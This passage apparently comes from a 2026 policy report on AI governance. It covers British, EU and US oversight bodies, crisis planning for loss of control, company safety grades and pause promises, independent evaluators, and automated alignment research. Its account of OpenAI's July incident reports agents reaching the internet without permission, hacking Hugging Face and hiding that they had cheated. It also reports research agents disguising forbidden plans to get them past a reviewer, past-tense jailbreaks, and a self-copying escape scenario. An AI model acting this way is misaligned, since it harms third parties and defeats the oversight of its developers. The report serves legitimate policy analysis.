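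According to Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute's budget of nearly $90 million is close to what the American estimates recommend. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Some of CAISI's findings could be secret, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

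The institute is also better connected to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it publishes guidance with the National Cyber Security Centre. When it tested Mythos and Fable before their release, the two bodies could advise British companies on protecting themselves.

But the institute cannot delay a release. According to Hansard, one peer said that the institute's testers had found ways around the new models' safeguards, including some that might extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that each sector's regulators were best placed to understand the risks in that sector.

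Anthropic says testers found no method that defeated its safeguards across a wide range of tasks, so it may have had good reasons to go ahead. But the company made that judgement itself, and no British official could overrule it. Sector regulators don't solve this problem. A bank regulator, for example, can tell banks how to use a model, but it isn't responsible for whether the model helps someone make a poison.

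The June restriction showed another weakness, Britain's dependence on decisions made in Washington. British users lost access to both models, and the minister could tell the Lords only that the government was in touch with the Americans and monitoring the situation.

Britain's plans for a loss of control over AI are also unclear. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated preparation for it across government. The answer from the minister Kanishka Narayan, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but names no lead department, committee or plan. Ministers may have a plan they prefer not to discuss, but the MP asked only about the mechanisms.

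Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plans could partly fill this gap. On 30 November 2026, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The committee could settle which department leads in an emergency. Legal powers will take longer because Burnham wants to agree international principles before introducing a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026).

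### European powers that arrived slowly

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they negotiated it. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of those models began a year later.

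The Commission began to have enforcement powers over those duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). These powers are much closer to what a regulator would need than anything CAISI or the British institute has.

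The European Commission's AI Office, which has to use these powers, employed more than 125 people in 2025, according to the Commission. They included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes European AI, so the number available to examine frontier models was much smaller. A company under investigation might easily have more specialists than that working on a single model.

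The Commission's first serious test may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after the companies' agents hacked other systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so a formal investigation would begin about five months later at the earliest, although the Commission had reportedly begun questioning the companies by mid-October.

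A slower procedure lets the companies learn what the Commission suspects and respond, which Anthropic could not do before the June order took effect. But five months is a long time if AI research is moving at almost twice its former speed, and a model that had really escaped would be free to act before the investigation finished.

The EU AI Act may not apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic agent hacks. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that this exemption protects the companies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). The Commission could reply that a test is no longer laboratory research once the agent breaks into another company's computers. If the lawyers are right, Europe's main AI law has a gap at the stage of development when the hacks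 happened.

### Planning for an emergency

Even a well-staffed regulator with strong powers would have to decide who does what in a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments usually list possible risks in a register, rank them by likelihood and impact, and prepare mainly for the ones at the top. This works well for floods, which have a long record, but nobody can give a reliable probability for an AI escaping control.

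Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. It also treats AI as a slow, chronic problem that makes other risks worse. A sudden AI emergency can therefore be left out, however severe. Even a correct ranking may not help much. Influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread widely through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did.

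#### Crossing scenarios with capabilities

The alternative is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different emergencies. In one of the paper's examples, an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency shut the computers down.

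Mengesha and colleagues cover four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. They vary the scenarios within each kind using three yes-or-no questions, which give eight combinations. For loss of control, the questions are whether few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has happened. This method stops planners from filling the list with variations on one threat, as American officials did in the 2000s when 12 of their 15 national emergency scenarios concerned terrorism.

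They then list 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". For each scenario, a rater answers five questions about each capability:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government do it in time without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, on a scale of three?
- How much harm would it do to others, on the same scale?

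The first three answers are yes or no. A government can then choose capabilities by any rule it prefers. A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do serious harm, while another might consider only the worst disasters.

#### What the pilot found

The researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and judged that governments could not improvise most of them. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparation was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing health and security agencies could do some of the work.

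Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". If that is right, each capability would have to be very reliable. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of working, all of them would work only 28 percent of the time. But a partial response might still save lives, so their conclusion is probably too strong.

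Two capabilities, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under almost every rule. The researchers suggest that governments could start on such measures before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But most of the rules are similar, because they count any capability that is at least partly effective. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions dropped to 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use rose to 32 percent, the highest figure under that rule.

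Coordination helps in most emergencies but is seldom enough to end one. A government that held meetings and exercises but could not disconnect a dangerous AI system would look better prepared than it was.

The researchers rightly treat their rankings as tentative, since they wrote the scenarios, chose the capabilities and gave the ratings themselves. A proper version would need many experts, because rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 combinations, with up to five answers for each. The method also assumes a generally competent government and doesn't examine any real one. CAISI's record in 2026 suggests that this assumption is optimistic, because a government can have the right experts and still leave them out of the decision.

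#### Plans for particular threats

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith, Katzke and Bullock, 2024) looks more closely at fewer threats. It assesses whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three: an AI that escapes control, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. It identifies gaps and recommends ways to close them. The study covers more than the one class of threat that Mengesha and colleagues describe, and it examines a real government, which their own pilot does not.

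In *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning*, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2025) argue for a plan to respond to one danger, loss of control of AI, and outline how to begin it. This narrower approach suits the details of an emergency. A table of capabilities can show that a government must be able to cut off computing power, but a plan must also specify who calls the cloud company at night and what legal authority they will cite. The wider approach can then show which of those arrangements would be useful in other crises.

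Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU and California already require companies to report certain serious AI incidents, and that New York will do so from January 2027. These reports help only if the offices that receive them can work out what happened and act on it, so the new laws make building that capacity more urgent.

The cheapest of their recommendations is to choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and check that it has working contacts with AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand. In the June dispute over Fable, the order came on a Friday, and the head of CAISI held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following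 Monday.

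## Whether AI companies are prepared for what they are building

An official who calls an AI company in an emergency needs to reach someone who knows what its models are doing and has the authority to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and nobody at OpenAI realised for about a week. One incident at one company could be bad luck, so this section first compares the leading companies.

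### The AI Safety Index

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. The results include:

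| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Existential safety, which includes preventing a loss of control, was the weakest area across the industry, and six of the nine companies failed it. (The institute's summary says no company exceeded C-, but the best grade in its table is D+.)

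The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's average was 2.28, and C+ starts at 2.3, so its drop from C+ in the previous edition may reflect a tiny change. Anthropic missed a B- by a similar margin. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The institute is not neutral. It has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but the facts would have been the same, including that four of the nine companies had not published a full safety framework.

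The reviewers also relied mostly on public documents, plus a survey that five companies answered. The four that did not answer scored lowest. Those companies may take less care or just disclose less, and the index can't easily separate the two.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine its models, whereas a few closed companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. That is a reasonable defence of open models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework, since a company can publish both its weights and a framework.

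Public documents could not reveal what was happening inside OpenAI. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran many tests and worked with various outside testers. By then an OpenAI team had seen agents get around their restrictions during training, but the company did not disclose this until August. The reviewers did identify a relevant weakness, and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely, rather than afterwards.

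### Promises to pause

Several companies have published frameworks built on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a specified measure once it finds that a model has a particular dangerous ability. The strictest measure is to stop development. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the promise depend on what their competitors did.

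The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models whose risk was "high" or lower after safeguards, with no exception for competition. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

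Promises to pause can have no effect when they depend on what competitors do. Suppose two companies each promise to pause at a threshold unless the other is about to cross it. If they approach it together, both have an excuse and neither pauses, even though each would have kept an unconditional promise.

There is a serious argument for the conditions. A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that the company would break. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, says companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe, a stronger claim than OpenAI's 2025 wording supports. But OpenAI's leaders would judge whether the conditions had been met, and the reviewers object that those leaders can also override its internal safety advisory group.

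On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber abilities, and it slowed the release. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Rules written before anyone could study such a model probably needed revision. But a company that rewrites its limits just as it reaches them can choose limits it already expects to meet, and no outside body had to approve the new limits.

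### The July incident at OpenAI

During testing, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from two news reports on its technical findings, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

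| Date | What people did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff opened an incident and fixed the weaknesses they knew about; evaluations later resumed |
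| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed that someone had broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but finding out took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

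OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop the agents. The team that saw the behaviour in May had information that the leaders of the July response lacked. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of the signs.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations, which also lacked the safeguards that protect customers. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident.

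#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most useful reform was to make pausing the default response to the most serious alerts. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these alerts now go to safety, security and research staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

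OpenAI aims to send each alert within half an hour of its monitors detecting a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour. That would be much faster than the 22 days between the June alert and the July investigation. The pause still depends on employees being willing to interrupt expensive work at short notice, and on their managers supporting them when an alert turns out to be false. OpenAI says it has written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

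The company's response delayed training and required more compute. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring also takes extra compute equal to roughly a fifth of the inference it covers. A company with 10,000 chips running monitored agents would need about 2,000 more to monitor them.

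#### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, to investigate. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts they received concentrated on that week.

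The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. METR thanked OpenAI for the access and called it an excellent precedent. In their 91-page report, the researchers found that the agents had mostly been trying to hide that they had already cheated. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to a test.

The terms left out much of what matters for judging the company. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, but the worst management failures concerned who knew about the problem in May and why word of it didn't reach people who could have acted. The public has only OpenAI's account of those failures, which the company was still reviewing in late August. State officials may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that month and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

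### Disputes over OpenAI's safety staff

The new rules depend on safety staff who feel able to use them. In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. According to a correction in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

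According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that separate senior researchers now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The disagreement is largely about whether they are still one team.

Spreading the work out puts the people assessing a danger closer to the engineers who can fix it, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But a central team is easier to hold responsible, and the incident had just shown the problem with different groups each knowing only some of the facts. The previous head of safety left the same month as the change. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other groups that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, along with a seven-person team that promoted the company's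 mission.

A more serious dispute began on 1 October, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

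The three give a different account, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

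Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said publicly which rules each person broke. It may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private. But even if the dismissals were justified, the silence does harm, because remaining employees cannot tell which conversations with outside investigators could get them fired. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR has not come true. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other groups work inside the company.

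### What employees say about unreleased models

Later that month, the journalist Madison Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. The report draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

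Two dozen anonymous sources are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter, so these accounts don't show how common the worry is. But some employees have said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed. Another researcher, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that more senior employees worried more.

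Coxon anticipated and denied the charge that such warnings are marketing, which some people suspect because a frightening product also sounds impressive. People are unlikely to give up their jobs to advertise the company they are leaving, and a company preparing to sell shares gains little when its staff say its next product may be impossible to sell.

Keeping a model private doesn't remove the danger, as Anthropic told Mills. In August the company described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and producing data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). OpenAI also never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Companies have built many of their safeguards around the decision to release a model, so a model kept in-house can be powerful and heavily used but less well protected.

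### Whether competition can raise standards

The companies have shown real restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a little over 40 organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. It expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months, so the restriction gave defenders a temporary head start (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)). OpenAI later slowed Astra, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model.

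They also publish far more about their risks than the law has usually required. In August Anthropic released a 186-page risk report and said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards described there (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Outsiders can find flaws in a company's published reasoning, but they have a much harder time checking whether its staff follow the safeguards every day, which staff at OpenAI failed to do.

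Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which customers, employees and journalists ask why rivals have not adopted its good safety practices, and the rivals then copy them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on the same pressure. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in its survey at first, but that it now affected their internal discussions.

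Some practices have spread in a way that fits this theory. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed test incidents in the weeks after OpenAI did. Five companies have also published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so legislators may deserve at least some of the credit.

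Four companies weakened their promises to pause. A company that refuses a customer can also lose business to a competitor. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute with the company and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026), although OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

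A race to the top works best for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice for the reputation they earn, such as publishing a framework. It works less well for using a fifth more compute to monitor private tests, because customers would never know if a company skipped it, or for stopping a training run, because the company could lose its lead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. That week Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

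## Whether safety research and testing can keep pace

Some AI executives want outsiders to restrain the field, but those outsiders know less about the newest models than the executives do. A government cannot enforce a limit on dangerous models unless someone can identify them in time.

AI changes within months, while evidence about its effects takes much longer to collect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the result the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It does not recommend particular policies.

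One of its examples of how an early rule can go wrong is the training compute threshold. Some governments decide which models need extra precautions by how much compute was used to train them. That made sense when more training was the main way to improve a model. Developers have since learned to get better answers by giving a trained model more compute when it responds, so a model below the legal threshold may be more capable than legislators expected.

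Evidence can also go out of date before anyone uses it. The report, published in February 2026, covers research from before December 2025. According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI stopped them, so the February judgement may still have been right, but officials could not safely have relied on it for a year.

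### What tests can miss

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't measure the ability they are supposed to. For example, a model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out implausible answers, without being able to solve the problem. Good scores also don't reliably predict how a model will behave with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

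Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers have got past some models' safeguards just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Developers have to find and fix all such weaknesses, because one is enough for someone to misuse the model.

Tests for dangerous knowledge are most informative when a model fails them. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen is unlikely to help a novice make a weapon. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the novice would still need materials and practical skill. Several companies faced this problem in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They therefore released the models with additional safeguards.

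Models are also becoming too capable for their tests. A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer show which is better. AI has scored 94 percent on FrontierMath, for example, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Testers can write harder questions, but for dangerous abilities they would often have to replace a cheap written test with a slow and expensive experiment.

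The result of a test also depends on how much the tester spends. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on 2 percent of attempts. A tester who pays for 10 attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who pays for 200 has a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Official testers have small budgets by the industry's standards. The American and British testing bodies together have about $105 million a year, while developing one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for two more years and the testers' budgets stayed the same, those budgets would fall by more than 90 percent relative to the cost of developing a single model. Testers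 don't need to match developers' budgets, because testing a model is much cheaper than building one. But without funding on that scale, independent researchers cannot repeat a company's training to find out how a problem arose.

### Automated safety research

The gap would be less worrying if AI could do much of the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, and the automated researchers were agents running its Claude Opus 4.8.

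For each problem, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing how well it works.
3. Submit the code to another AI, which rejects forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions.
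4. Use the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and share the score.

The score measures how much a method closes the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result. It combines three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 percent on another, the ordinary average is 42.5 percent but the geometric mean is 20 percent. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

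The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they probably did more than teach a model to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

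The comparison favored the automated agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The strongest researchers at the leading companies might also have done better. Still, at about $4 an hour each, five agents cost only about $960 for two days, not counting the chips they used for training. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200.

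A further experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's usual alignment training. But Sonnet was trying to raise the early version's score on that same audit, which covered only the ten problems, so the two versions may differ more in other ways.

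Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as the best came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 itself classified the suspicious cases as cheating or not, and it might miss tricks that a more determined agent would use.

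### When there is no score to improve

These problems suited automation because people had already built tests for them. An agent could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score, without knowing beforehand which was best. Much of alignment research has no such score. Nobody has a benchmark for failures not yet seen, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt takes half an hour, an agent can try 96 ideas in two days, but if each takes three days, it cannot finish even one in that time.

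Researchers then have to judge which ideas deserve the time, and AI has so far been poor at this. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. That model did little better than guessing, since coin flipping would usually score between 40 and 60 percent on a test of that size.

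Newer models have not improved on this. In Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two recent models scored close to chance and Astra scored below it. The test has too few pairs to show that judgement is declining, but the results give no sign that rapid progress in mathematics and programming has improved it. If people match the experts only about three quarters of the time, developers also lack a reliable answer key for training a better judge.

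*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study of AI research in general, supports the same conclusion. It gave six models the research published up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that appeared in 2026. The models chose topics and methods similar to those of human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. A good new idea would also differ from published work, but in blind reviews, experts gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared.

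The reviewers also found that the gap between the AI proposals and the human papers was smallest in presentation and largest in expected chance of success. That combination is dangerous in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each AI helps to align its more capable successor. It argues that the research could be convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. A company would then release the successor in the false belief that it was safe, whereas if the research had found no solution, the company would know that it had failed.

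Automation could therefore improve AI's measured safety faster than its actual safety. A company might lower its models' scores for deception and sycophancy every month while a failure that nobody measures gets worse. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI. Researchers could test such a model on past generations, which would make part of an open-ended problem measurable. Its predictions would be less reliable for failures unlike any seen before.

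### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that the problem behind OpenAI's July incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company uses and monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

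Two companies now let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

#### METR at Anthropic

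According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 12 August to 29 October investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so most of METR's best evidence is missing from the public report. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern, particularly for people who want to slow the AI race. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

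Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot check the conclusions for themselves. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration using Anthropic's own index of AI ability, but a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others, but readers have little chance of working out which is right.

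Outside reviewers with inside access have still disagreed with companies in useful ways. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August edition, using a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

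That finding came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it concerned. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its former speed, it had by then made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. METR may have warned the company sooner in private, but governments and the public could not use the warning until it was published.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared centre as METR. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is evidence that it does not simply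 approve whatever the company writes. But it does not address Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority that a bank cannot revoke.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

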